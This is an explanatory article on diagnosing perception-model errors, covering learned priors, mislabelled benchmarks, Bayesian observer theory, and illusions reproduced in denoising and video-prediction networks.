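# Evaluating perception models: telling faults from errors caused by learned priors

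## What it means for a perception model to be wrong

A perception model is a computer program that turns images or other sensor readings into statements about the world, such as which animal a photograph shows or whether a pedestrian is crossing the road. Engineers train it on a large collection of examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and training keeps whatever regularities help the program give the right answers. The program works well on inputs that resemble the examples but can go wrong on others. These errors can have quite different causes, and the wrong answer alone rarely shows which cause applies.

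When asked how many legs are visible in a picture of a three-legged peacock, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, will often answer "2". This is the running example in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The model may be unable to count legs, or it may be able to count them but answer from a learned expectation that birds have two. The picture may also be ambiguous, since the third leg could pass for a shadow. Ambiguity is the least likely explanation here, because Wang and colleagues kept a picture only if two annotators who didn't know the intended answer both chose it. Many of the errors also went away once the prompt included solved examples, which suggests that the models could count but had answered from the expectation instead.

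### From pixels to an answer

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. A colour picture 480 pixels on a side has 691,200 of them, because each pixel has one number each for red, green and blue. Readings from radar, or from lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), are also entered as numbers. A model puts these numbers through a long series of simple calculations, and the result depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a procedure compares the model's output on each example with the recorded answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference slightly. After training, the weights normally stay fixed.

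*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains that the designs differ in how they combine distant parts of a picture. A convolutional neural network applies small filters to neighbouring pixels, then more filters to the results, gradually combining edges into shapes and shapes into objects. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. From the start, each token can draw on information from all the others. A vision-language model (VLM) feeds image tokens into a language model along with the question. The language model gives each possible next word a probability and builds its answer from the likely ones.

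When a VLM answers "two" for the peacock's legs, it has typically given "two" more probability than "three". The mechanism doesn't require it to count. The model may have located the legs and counted them, or it may have recognised a peacock and recalled the usual number. On an ordinary peacock both routes give the same answer, so nobody can tell from the answer alone which one the model used.

### Ground truth

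Testers score a model's answer against the *ground truth*, which is the answer they treat as correct. This is easy to establish for a peacock that someone has deliberately given a third leg, but harder for ordinary photographs.

ImageNet is the standard collection for testing image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Its validation set has 50,000 photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained a team of annotators to label all of them again. About 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The original label typically came from the search query used to find the photograph. One photograph of a sidewinder was labeled "Saharan horned viper", a species that looks almost identical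 to a non-expert. The team confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

In some cases, there was no fact for the annotators to find by looking more carefully. They had to settle questions like "is a toy gun a toy (or a gun)?", so ground truth depends partly on a decision about what the question means.

### What a prior is

A *prior* is what a model expects before it weighs the present input. Some priors come from the design. A convolutional network has built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object stays the same wherever it appears in the frame. Other priors come from the training data, which for VLMs includes text. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models learn visual facts from text alone, such as that chickens have two legs or that the US flag has 50 stars,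 and that VLMs may inherit these expectations.

"Expects" is shorthand for a probability, and researchers can measure it. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, put a question to a model without any evidence and compare the probabilities of two candidate answers. For the peacock, their measure would be

$$\pi_0 = \log \frac{P(\text{two} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{three} \mid \text{question})}$$

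A positive value means the model favors "two" before it receives a picture. Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to combine this prior with the evidence.

However, a probe that leaves out the picture could miss much of the prior that matters. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) replaced the name of the subject in their counting questions with a generic word ("parrot" became "animal"), and the models' errors hardly changed. The pull towards the usual count therefore seems to start when the model recognises the animal in the picture.

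Priors usually help. Nearly all peacocks have two legs, so "two" is a sensible answer when a model is asked to count the legs in a blurry photograph of a peacock. But a strong prior also makes a model look more perceptive than it is. Of the 16 VLMs that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, Sonnet 5 was the most accurate on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%. Its accuracy on pictures with an unusual count was only 47.5%, well below that of two smaller open-weight models.

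### Illusions, adversarial inputs and distribution shift

Testers therefore look for inputs on which the usual answer and the true answer come apart.

One source is the study of human vision. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two discs of equal size look unequal because large discs surround one and small discs surround the other. People judge size partly by context, which normally helps but misleads them here. Researchers show such figures to models to see whether they make the same mistake. VLMs may have been trained on text about the illusion, so Vo and colleagues also drew versions in which the two central discs differ in size and a model that repeats the textbook answer is wrong. These versions, like the three-legged peacock, are *counterfactual images*, which someone has altered so that the usual answer is wrong.

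An *adversarial input* is an input that somebody has deliberately changed, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cat. An attacker works out which tiny change to each pixel would push the classifier furthest from that label and applies all the changes. The classifier then gives a different label, although a person still sees the same cat. Yang and colleagues count this sensitivity to individual pixels among errors with no human counterpart.

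*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It can arise without anyone designing it, as it does every evening for a model trained on daytime street scenes. It can also be hard to spot. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) recounts that when researchers collected new test photographs by following ImageNet's protocol, every model's accuracy fell.

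### Faults, prior-mismatch errors and invalid tests

A wrong answer on any of these tests still needs to be explained. A *prior-mismatch error* occurs when a model relies on a prior that fits its training data but not the input. A *fault* is a cause of error that no reasonable prior explains, such as a missing ability, a flaw in one trained model, a software bug or a broken sensor. An *invalid test* is a test item whose "correct" answer is wrong, ambiguous or impossible to determine from the input, so the model may not have erred.

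*Your other Left!* (2025) tested VLMs on left-or-right questions about organs in medical scans and found both a prior mismatch and a missing ability. In the standard view, the patient's right side appears on the left of the image, so the anatomy book and the image give opposite answers. GPT-4o and Pixtral gave the anatomy-book answer more often than the one in the image, but did well when the questions no longer named the organs, so their prior had misled them. Janus Pro and Llama 3.2 struggled with relative position itself, doing poorly even when the image was just a few markers on a white background, with no anatomy to have expectations about.

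The definition of a fault depends heavily on the word "reasonable". With enough ingenuity, one can describe almost any mistake as an expectation that the model misapplied. That description is useful only if there is evidence for the prior apart from the single error. One such sign is that the wrong answers cluster on the usual answer. Vo and colleagues call the share of answers that match the expected wrong answer the "bias rate". In the *CounterCount* tests, 77% of the errors on altered pictures gave the normal count, whereas a model that was merely bad at counting would have scattered its answers more widely. Nearly a quarter of the errors still need another explanation. On pictures of symbols, the models reached only 66% accuracy even before anyone had altered the pictures, so a clash with a prior cannot explain all the errors there.

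Even popular benchmarks can contain many invalid tests. POPE asks VLMs whether a given object appears in a picture. An audit in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) estimated that nearly one in ten POPE questions has a wrong or ambiguous label. In one ambiguous case, the answer depends on whether the surface under some plates counts as a dining table.

Bad test items are concentrated where testers look for hard examples. Guo examined the 1,892 ImageNet photographs that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Of those with a settled new annotation, 61% had been mislabelled, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. Only 11% were useful hard examples, meaning correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything actually present.

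This matters because people often reason that if every model fails an item, the models must all lack the same ability. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of basic visual skills, interprets its own results this way. In a round that predates its figures for GPT-6 Astra, all eight models failed the same 461 of 2,876 items in each of three runs, including 61.8% of the counting items. A shared weakness in counting is quite plausible, but Guo's numbers are a good reason to check the answer key for those 461 items first.

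### Errors with more than one cause

A single error can belong to more than one class. In *BaseRSI*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed a VLM another three-legged bird, a large flightless one from the test set of Vo and colleagues. In 9 of 10 runs the model answered two, and its written reasoning went from "bird" to "two legs", as it would in a prior mismatch. But the model was using only 16 image tokens for the legs. When the researchers modified it to use 280, it answered three in every run. The modification added visual detail without changing the model's expectation about birds. The coarse view had weakened the evidence, so the prior determined the answer.

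Seeing more detail does not always correct a model's error. On a picture of an Audi logo with a fifth ring, the finer view alone fixed none of the runs. A different edit, which added a procedure for trusting what is visible over the typical value, produced the right answer in 2 of 3 runs by itself. These examples come from a handful of runs on single pictures, so they cannot show how often this happens.

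*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) measured the effect of learned priors across more material. The researchers recoloured objects in photographs, such as making a banana purple, and then removed the colour from the picture in steps. They asked the models for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object". In five of six models, naming the object cut the probability of reporting the colour shown by 6 to 12% before any colour was removed and by 10 to 36% at the fourth step, so the prior had more influence when the visual evidence was weaker.

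If so much purple is drained that none is visible, "yellow" is a sensible guess and the item is no longer a valid test. There is no sharp point at which the error stops being the model's and becomes the tester's. In such cases, it is more useful to ask which change would have prevented the error than to look for a single cause.

### Cause and acceptability

Knowing whether an error came from a fault or a learned prior does not settle whether the error is acceptable. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski et al., 2025) tested 25 VLMs on medical images of people with rare anatomy and on matched images of typical anatomy. Mean accuracy was 71% on the typical images and 28% on the rare ones. When a person's kidneys had fused into one organ, the models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases.

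This expectation is statistically very accurate. Horseshoe kidney, the most familiar form of fused kidney, affects roughly 1 person in 500, so considering that condition alone, a program that always answered "two kidneys" would be right about 99.8% of people. It would also be wrong about every patient who has the condition, and a missed variant can lead to the wrong treatment plan or a late diagnosis. The prior fully explains the error but doesn't make it any safer. The images were readable, since three medical students scored 83.0% on the rare anatomy. When frontier models had the option to answer "Unsure", they chose it for only 2.5% of the atypical images.

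A distortion can be useful. Human vision exaggerates the contrast where a light area meets a dark one, an effect known as Mach bands, and Yang and colleagues note that this helps radiologists pick out faint boundaries between tissues. A VLM that cannot reliably count past ten has a fault, but it may never matter in a tool for captioning holiday photographs. Whether an error is acceptable depends on what people use the model for and how much harm a mistake would do, not on what caused it.

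### Different causes, different repairs

The right repair depends on the cause. If a model lacks an ability, Wang and colleagues argue, it needs different data, training or architecture. If it has the ability but a prior overrides it, a better prompt may be enough. A finer view was the right repair for the flightless bird but not for the Audi logo. If the lens is cracked or the radar unit is misaligned, the sensor needs repair, and more training data is at best a workaround.

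If the test is invalid, the test should be repaired rather than the model. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the wrong labels in POPE and removed the ambiguous questions, after which some models, including two versions of InternVL2.5, dropped to the bottom of the ranking. Retraining a model until it agreed with the original labels would have taught it the annotators' mistakes.

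## What the theory of optimal inference predicts about errors

To call an error a prior mismatch, researchers need evidence for the prior apart from the error itself. The theory of optimal inference, from the study of human vision, provides one kind of evidence. It describes the best way to combine an expectation with an uncertain measurement, so it predicts how large an error should be and how the error should change as the image gets worse.

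### From unconscious inference to Bayes' rule

In the 1860s the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that seeing depends on "unconscious inference". The light reaching the eye is compatible with many scenes, so the visual system has to settle on one, which it does automatically, using past experience. Knowing that the result is wrong doesn't change it, so people still see the sun sink behind a stationary horizon even though they know that the horizon is what moves. Many psychologists rejected the idea because they took inference to be conscious by definition.

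That objection has little force against the modern version, which is a calculation. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, write $W$ for the state of the world and $I$ for the image, and use Bayes' rule:

$$P(W \mid I) = \frac{P(I \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(I)}$$

The *likelihood* $P(I \mid W)$ is the probability of getting this image if the world is in state $W$. Combining it with the prior $P(W)$ gives the *posterior* $P(W \mid I)$. For example, a circular outline could come from a sphere or from a long object seen exactly end-on. Both would produce the image, so the likelihood does not distinguish between them. Spheres are common and look circular from every side, so the sphere has the higher posterior probability.

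A posterior is a set of probabilities, and a system still has to choose an answer. The theory therefore adds a *loss*, $L(W, a)$, which measures how bad it is to answer $a$ when the truth is $W$. The best answer is the one with the lowest expected loss. If all errors are equally bad, that is the most probable state. For a continuous quantity such as speed, this would make a tiny error as bad as an enormous one, so researchers often use the squared error instead, which makes the mean of the posterior the best answer. A *Bayesian observer* is a model of perception that follows these steps.

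### A preference for slow speeds

The best-known application to illusions concerns motion. A moving edge seen through a small window reveals only the motion perpendicular to it, so the visual system has to combine several edges to work out how an object moves. People sometimes get this wrong. A thin rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally when it stands out clearly from the background, but diagonally when it is faint. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally in both cases. Earlier accounts could fit these results only by switching between rules.

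Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, replaced the rules with the assumptions that measurements are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion. At low contrast, the measurements are consistent with a wide range of velocities, so the prior has more influence. The edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so they provide little information about its motion along one direction. The prior favors the diagonal velocity because it is slower than the true one. The edges of a fat rhombus point in quite different directions, so the prior has much less influence.

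The model has one adjustable number, the ratio of the measurement noise to the width of the prior. Weiss and colleagues set it by hand for each experiment, but no setting could make the model more accurate on thin rhombuses than on fat ones, or on faint ones than on clear ones. The model also estimates lower speeds for fainter patterns, as people do, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. It matched the exact amounts less well. When people compare the speeds of two patterns, their judgment depends mainly on the ratio of the patterns' contrasts and hardly on the total contrast. The model reproduced this only after researchers replaced physical contrast with a measure of perceived contrast.

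### A worked example

The same reasoning works with a single speed. Suppose that speeds along a line follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, with negative values for motion in the opposite direction. An observer who knows this distribution takes a measurement $m$, which equals the true speed plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The best estimate under squared error is

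$$\hat{v} = k\,m, \qquad k = \frac{4}{4 + \sigma^2}$$

so the observer shrinks each measurement towards 0, and shrinks it more when the noise is greater. Now let an object move at speed 6, which is three standard deviations from the mean.

| Measurement variance | Weight $k$ | Average estimate at speed 6 | Mean squared error over all speeds (Bayesian / raw) | Mean squared error at speed 6 (Bayesian / raw) |
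|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.8 / 1 | 2.08 / 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2 / 4 | 10 / 4 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 / 16 | 23.68 / 16 |

At variance 4, the Bayesian estimate halves the mean squared error over all speeds, from 4 to 2, and no other rule does better. At speed 6, however, its mean squared error is 10, compared with 4 for the raw measurement. The average estimate is 3 too low, which contributes $3^2 = 9$, and the noise that remains after halving the measurement contributes 1.

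So the rule that is best on average does worse than the raw measurement in unusual cases. It is more accurate for speeds up to about 3.5 in either direction, which make up about 92% of what the observer will meet. The three-legged peacock is comparable to the speeds in the other 8%.

### A test for the influence of a prior

The average estimate falls short of a true speed $v$ by

$$v - k\,v = \frac{\sigma^2}{4 + \sigma^2}\,v$$

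When the evidence is perfect, the prior causes no shortfall in the observer's estimate. The shortfall grows with the noise, until the observer ignores the measurement and answers 0. If the true speed is 6, a badly calibrated sensor that always reads 2 units too low would give an average of 4 at every noise level. Researchers can therefore keep the true speed fixed, increase the noise in steps and see whether the error grows. They can also test a speed of −6, where the prior would make the estimates too high but the sensor would still read 2 units too low.

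People's errors often follow this pattern. In *Sensory reliability takes priority over the central tendency effect*, people estimated durations and lengths, and their answers drifted towards the average of what they had recently encountered. The drift was larger when they judged space by hearing or time by sight, the less reliable sense in each case. The purple bananas from the previous section also fit the pattern, since naming the object had more effect after the researchers removed colour from the picture.

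However, other mechanisms can produce the same curve. A speed detector whose output shrinks at low contrast would also report faint objects as slow, without using a prior. So would an observer that guesses more often when the evidence is poor. Suppose that at variance 4 it answers 0 on half the trials and reports the raw measurement on the rest. Its average answer at speed 6 is 3.0, the same as the Bayesian average. A test that records only averages can't distinguish the two, but one that records individual answers can, because the Bayesian estimates cluster around 3 with a variance of 1, while the guesser's answers fall into two groups and have a variance of 11.

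A third possibility is that the system has learned to shrink its answers without storing a prior. Yuille and Kersten note that the best decision depends only on the posterior, which a neural network can learn directly from examples. In that case the training data still explain the error, but the network may contain no separate expectation to find or edit.

### Can any behaviour be called optimal?

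A more general objection is that researchers who choose the prior after seeing the errors can perhaps make almost any behaviour look optimal.

Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem*, a result in statistics from the 1940s, makes this worry precise. A decision rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some state. The theorem says that, under fairly general conditions, every admissible rule is the best rule for some prior, or a limit of such rules.

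The reason is easiest to follow with two states, slow and fast. Each rule is a point on a graph, with its average loss in the slow state on one axis and its average loss in the fast state on the other. If a system may also choose between rules at random, the points fill a convex region. The admissible rules lie on its lower-left edge. For any point on that edge, a straight line can be drawn through it with the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives two weights, one for each state, and the rule at that point has the lowest possible weighted loss. The weights, scaled to add up to 1, are a prior.

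Even the raw measurement in the worked example is a limit, because $k$ approaches 1 as the prior gets wider. But the theorem doesn't cover every rule. At variance 4, a rule that adds 1 to every measurement has a mean squared error of 5 at every speed, against 4 for the raw measurement, so no prior makes it the best rule. To justify it, one would have to change another assumption, for instance by penalizing underestimates more than overestimates.

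The freedom to change the loss makes things worse. For a given image, the best answer $a$ is the one that minimises

$$\sum_w P(I \mid w)\,P(w)\,L(w, a)$$

Take any positive function $g(w)$. Multiply the prior by it, divide by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities still add up to 1, and divide the loss by $g(w)$:

$$\sum_w P(I \mid w)\,\frac{P(w)\,g(w)}{Z}\,\frac{L(w, a)}{g(w)} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_w P(I \mid w)\,P(w)\,L(w, a)$$

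The function $g$ cancels. The constant $1/Z$ is the same for every answer, so every decision stays the same.

For example, a braking system that has detected an ambiguous shape might use a prior probability of 10% for a pedestrian, a loss of 9 for missing one and a loss of 1 for braking unnecessarily. If $g$ is 5 for "pedestrian" and 5/9 for "no pedestrian", the prior becomes 50% and both errors have a loss of 1.8, but the system brakes in exactly the same cases. Nobody could tell from the braking alone whether the designers had assumed that pedestrians were common or that missing one was much worse than braking unnecessarily.

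Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, point out that the likelihood can also be part of this trade-off. A simpler problem is that the width of the prior can be confused with the amount of noise. In the worked example, $k = 0.5$ whether the prior and noise variances are both 4 or both 1. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) describes this problem in simulated data, where fixing either quantity at its true value made the estimate of the other much more accurate.

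### Measuring the prior and predicting new cases

The usual reply is that researchers should measure the prior separately instead of choosing it to fit the error, and then predict behaviour they haven't yet used.

Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, took the first step by using the variability of people's answers as well as their average error. This separates the two cases above, because the estimates have a variance of 1 when both quantities are 4 but only 0.25 when both are 1. Five people judged which of two moving patterns was faster, at many speeds and contrasts. How consistently they chose showed how noisy their measurements were. Given the noise, the size of the bias showed how steeply the prior fell, since for small noise

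$$\text{bias} \approx \sigma^2 \times \text{slope of } \log P(v)$$

(Researchers have since fitted similar curves to VLMs.) The recovered priors favored slow speeds. With 18 parameters, the model fitted nearly as well as separate curves for all 72 conditions, which needed 144. But the priors had much heavier tails than the mathematically convenient Gaussian that Weiss and colleagues had assumed, and for some people the Gaussian version did little better than chance.

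Stocker and Simoncelli also acknowledged how flexible their model was. If faint patterns had appeared faster at high speeds, a prior that rose at high speeds would have fitted that too. They therefore called for predictions about different tasks. *Biased perception leads to biased action* (2014) follows this approach and uses the prior and likelihood from an earlier study of speed perception to predict how people intercept a moving target.

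Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, tested Bayesian accounts of behaviour using the fact that a change in the prior can cancel a change in the loss function. They switched people between pairs of priors and loss functions that call for the same optimal behaviour. After a switch, someone who keeps track of the prior and loss function has a new pair to learn, whereas someone who has only learned a good response by trial and error has no reason to react. The results supported the Bayesian account for judging time intervals but not for adjusting to a rotation between seen and actual movements. Bayesian theory had been the classic explanation of both tasks, so its good fit to the rotation task had been misleading.

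Researchers can also use the model to look for new illusions. In *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2022) searched for images that would make a Bayesian observer confidently wrong about colour, size or faces. They expected viewers to disagree about the colour images because people's priors about lighting differ, and viewers did disagree. This is better evidence than another fit to a known illusion, although viewers might also disagree about an image that was merely ambiguous.

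Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, found that prior and loss can be confused when the loss is unknown, but that researchers can separate the two using responses at several noise levels. Because the cancellation by $g(w)$ works at every noise level, adding noise levels can help only if researchers also restrict the loss, for example to one that depends solely on the distance between the answer and the truth.

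Trained models are easier to study than people in this respect, because their developers chose the training loss and can often measure how frequently something occurs in the training data. If a model's errors can be explained only by a prior that doesn't match its training data, that is a reason to suspect a fault.

### Errors that occur even when the prior is right

A Bayesian observer can also go wrong because it has the wrong likelihood. Acerbi and colleagues allow for this by letting the noise an observer assumes differ from its actual noise. Suppose the measurement variance in the worked example is really 16 but the observer treats it as 1. It then uses $k = 0.8$ and has a mean squared error of 10.4 over all speeds. Ignoring the measurements and always answering 0 would give an error of 4.

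An observer can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the variance of its measurements. If the real variance is 1 and the observer assumes 16, its average estimate at speed 6 is 1.2. The estimate is this low because the observer gives a good measurement too little weight. The error is easy to mistake for the effect of an overly strong prior, but the prior is correct, so changing the observer's expectations about speed would be the wrong repair.

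Approximate calculation is another source of error. Exact Bayesian inference has to consider every possible scene, which is rarely practical, so programs often consider only a sample. Chandra and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. Summer highs in San Francisco average 70 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, and an old thermometer whose error has a standard deviation of 2 reads 100. The exact best estimate of the temperature is 95.86 degrees, and their sampling program gave 95.96. That difference is harmless, but the error could be larger for a picture, which has far more unknowns.

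Such errors needn't be random. *Optimality and Limitations of Audio-Visual Integration for Cognitive Systems* cites an argument by Beck and colleagues that most variability in behaviour comes from deterministic but suboptimal calculations rather than from noise. If so, a tester who treats all variability as noise will misestimate the likelihood, and then the prior.

### The size-weight illusion

Some illusions are the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. When people lift two objects that weigh the same and seem to be made of the same material, the smaller one feels heavier. The illusion persists even when they know the weights are equal, and after their grip has adjusted to the true weights, which takes only a few lifts.

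People expect the smaller object to be lighter, so combining that expectation with the felt weight should make it feel slightly lighter. Instead it feels heavier, and because perception moves away from the prior, some researchers have called the illusion "anti-Bayesian". This would correspond to a $k$ greater than 1 in the worked example, where no prior can make such a value optimal. Still, learned expectations seem to affect the illusion. *Mass Is All That Matters in the Size–Weight Illusion* describes an experiment in which people spent days lifting objects that were heavier the smaller they were. Their illusion weakened and eventually reversed.

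Peters, Ma and Shams (2016), in *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all*, proposed a more elaborate prior. Their observer considers three possibilities: the objects are equally dense, the smaller is denser, or the larger is denser. In their simulations, these have prior probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. When two objects of different sizes weigh the same, the evidence points to the smaller being denser. Under that hypothesis the observer also expects the smaller object to be heavier, which shifts the final weight estimate towards the illusion. Their experiments also confirmed a new prediction of the model.

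The other main repair changes how the observer encodes the measurement. It draws on *efficient coding*, the idea that a sensory system measures common values more finely than rare ones, like a ruler whose marks are close together around the usual values and far apart elsewhere. Misreading such a ruler by one mark produces a larger error away from the usual values than towards them. The likelihood therefore has a long tail on the side away from the prior's peak, and an observer that reports the mean of the posterior can be biased in that direction. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) describes how, in Wei and Stocker's version, noise in the outside world draws estimates towards the prior while noise inside the observer pushes them away.

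*Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics* (Bays, 2024) applied this to lifting. The precision of people's weight judgments varied with an object's size and weight in a way that matched how those properties occur together in everyday objects, and the resulting model predicted the strength of the illusion. Because its prior is tied to everyday objects, this account is harder to adjust after the fact.

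Researchers had tested both revised models mostly on pairs of equal weight, the case the models were meant to explain. Pisu, Graf and Adams (2025), in *The size-weight illusion and beyond*, had 30 people lift pairs from a set of 15 cubes that varied in size, weight and density. They read the three-hypothesis model as implying that the illusion should give way to the ordinary Bayesian effect when densities are nearly equal, but the illusion appeared even at very small differences in density. They also found the existing models inconsistent with their wider data. Their own formula accounts for 98% of the variation in perceived weight, but it describes the pattern without explaining why perception should work that way. None of the several Bayesian explanations of the illusion is settled yet.

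Some errors in vision are also hard to explain as simple attraction towards a prior. In *A Bayesian and efficient observer model*, people's judgments were attracted to earlier stimuli in the short term and repelled from them in the longer term, a pattern that Bayesian decoding could not explain without efficient coding. In *Motion direction biases around the clock*, errors went neither towards the frequent direction of motion nor systematically away from it. They often clustered on the horizontal, apparently because viewers defaulted to it when uncertain. A test that looks only for attraction would miss a prior that causes repulsion, but adding efficient coding to the theory makes it easier to fit almost any result.

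### Failures or by-products of good inference

Weiss and colleagues concluded that many motion illusions result from "a coherent computational strategy that is optimal under reasonable assumptions". On this view, calling the visual system defective because of an illusion is like calling the rule in the worked example defective because of its answer at speed 6. The argument holds if the prior matches the world in which the system operates and the rule is close to the best available. An illusion by itself is not evidence that either condition is met. Some trained networks also produce illusions, so the same question arises for them.

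Boyce, Lindsay and colleagues accept much of this account in *Optimality and limitations of audio-visual integration for cognitive systems* (2019), but they treat illusions as a drawback. One of their examples is the McGurk effect, in which people who watch lips form one syllable while hearing another often hear a third. Combining sight and sound usually helps, but here it produces a syllable that nobody spoke. They warn that an autonomous vehicle trained in one environment and moved to another could make hazardous errors for the same reason.

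The two views are compatible because one concerns the rule and the other concerns the answers it gives. How much the errors in unusual cases matter depends on how often those cases arise, which can change. Suppose the observer in the worked example moves to a place where speeds average 6 instead of 0, while the variance of the speeds and the measurement variance both remain 4. The old rule now has a mean squared error of 11, compared with 4 for the raw measurement and 2 for a rule with an updated prior.

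## Illusions in networks trained only on images

A human illusion could come from the statistics of the scenes people see or from something peculiar to human eyes and brains. Neural networks can help separate these explanations because researchers can control everything a network sees, which they can't do with a person. If a network learns from ordinary photographs, without any human reports of illusions, and still errs as people do, the error doesn't require human biology. A software bug is also an unlikely explanation, since there is no reason to expect one to reproduce human mistakes. The leading explanation is then the statistics of natural images, though people and networks may have other things in common.

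### Networks that clean up photographs

In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues trained six small convolutional networks to recover ImageNet photographs from copies that were noisy, blurred or both. Three had two hidden layers (layers between input and output) and three had four. The team also tested a 17-layer denoising network that other researchers had trained.

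They then gave the networks five brightness illusions. In White's illusion, for example, identical grey bars look lighter when they interrupt black stripes than when they interrupt white ones. These networks output images, so the researchers could compare the output brightness of two targets that were equally bright in the input. All three two-layer networks shifted the targets' brightness in the direction people perceive on four illusions, and two of them also did so on the fifth. Of the four-layer networks, one matched the human direction on three illusions, one on four and one on all five. The 17-layer network matched it on only two, and those shifts were tiny.

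The two-layer and 17-layer networks differed in a similar way on coloured versions of the illusions. In one, both targets had a green value of 1. The two-layer denoiser gave them values of 0.38 and 0.76, while the 17-layer network gave both 0.98. In another, the two-layer networks shifted the targets' colours in the opposite direction to the shift people see.

This method assumes that the output is what the network "sees", so Gomez-Villa and colleagues added a test modelled on human colour matching. They put a coloured patch on a coloured surround and searched for the patch on a neutral background that produced the same response in the network. The small networks had real illusions in this test, but their matches moved towards the colour of the surround, whereas people's move away from it. In the four-layer networks, the shift was about as large as in people.

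### Why the surround affects the target

To find out where the shifts came from, Gomez-Villa and colleagues approximated each small network with a single matrix $M$:

$$\mathbf{r} \approx M\,\mathbf{i}$$

Here $\mathbf{i}$ is the list of input pixel values and $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of output values. The approximation captured about 95% of the response. They then looked for patterns that the matrix strengthens or weakens without changing their form. In the network they examined most closely, these patterns were waves of light and dark, pink and green, or yellow-orange and blue, and resembled the main ways natural photographs vary.

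The classical theory of noise removal explains why. The best linear filter, the Wiener filter, multiplies each wave pattern by

$$\frac{S}{S + N}$$

where $S$ is the variance of that pattern in natural images and $N$ is the variance of the noise. This is the weight $k$ from the worked example on speed, with image variance in place of the variance of speeds. Fine detail varies little in photographs, so the filter weakens it most, which mixes each patch with its surroundings. The small networks smoothed colour especially strongly, so a patch took on some of the hue around it. The training goal also matters, because the deblurring networks learned to boost fine detail instead.

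A single matrix captured only 40% of the 17-layer network's response. That network was also much more accurate, with an error of 2% compared with 10–11% for the small ones. The illusion images contain no noise to remove, and Gomez-Villa and colleagues think this is one reason why the deeper network returned them almost unchanged. In the formula, the weight is 1 when $N$ is 0. A nearly linear network can't adjust its filter in this way, so it smooths a clean picture as if it were noisy. On this reading, the small networks' illusions come partly from an accurate prior about photographs and partly from a fault, their inability to recognise a clean input.

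*Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) looked for illusions inside larger denoising networks. It compared illusions with matched controls, which keep the layout but lack the misleading context. The illusions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much difference in activity between the two target regions as the controls did. The effect was concentrated in the middle of the network, where the image is most compressed. It collapsed there when the researchers shuffled the pixels within one region, so it depended on how the pixels were arranged and not just on their values. But a difference in internal activity is weaker evidence than a wrong output, since later layers could correct it.

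### Motion in a still picture

The Rotating Snakes illusion is a still picture of patterned rings that seem to turn. One proposed explanation is *predictive coding*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from the errors. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation with PredNet, a network based on predictive coding that learns to predict the next frame of a video. They trained it on footage from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps.

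They then gave PredNet the same still picture 20 times in a row. The correct prediction is another copy, so any movement between the predicted frames is illusory. After about 400,000 training frames, PredNet predicted rotation in the direction people see. It predicted almost no motion for control pictures with the same shapes and colours arranged so that they look still to people. In a follow-up, *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (2022), Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues reported that such networks separated a group of illusions from the other pictures in a set of 1,500.

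Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced the main result with a network that Watanabe's group had trained. They then trained ten more PredNets on the same footage, each from different random starting weights. Four predicted rotation in the direction people see, one predicted it in the opposite direction, and five predicted weak motion or no rotation. None predicted rotation for a greyscale version of the picture, although people see the illusion in that version. Ten more networks trained on greyscale video also failed to predict rotation for it.

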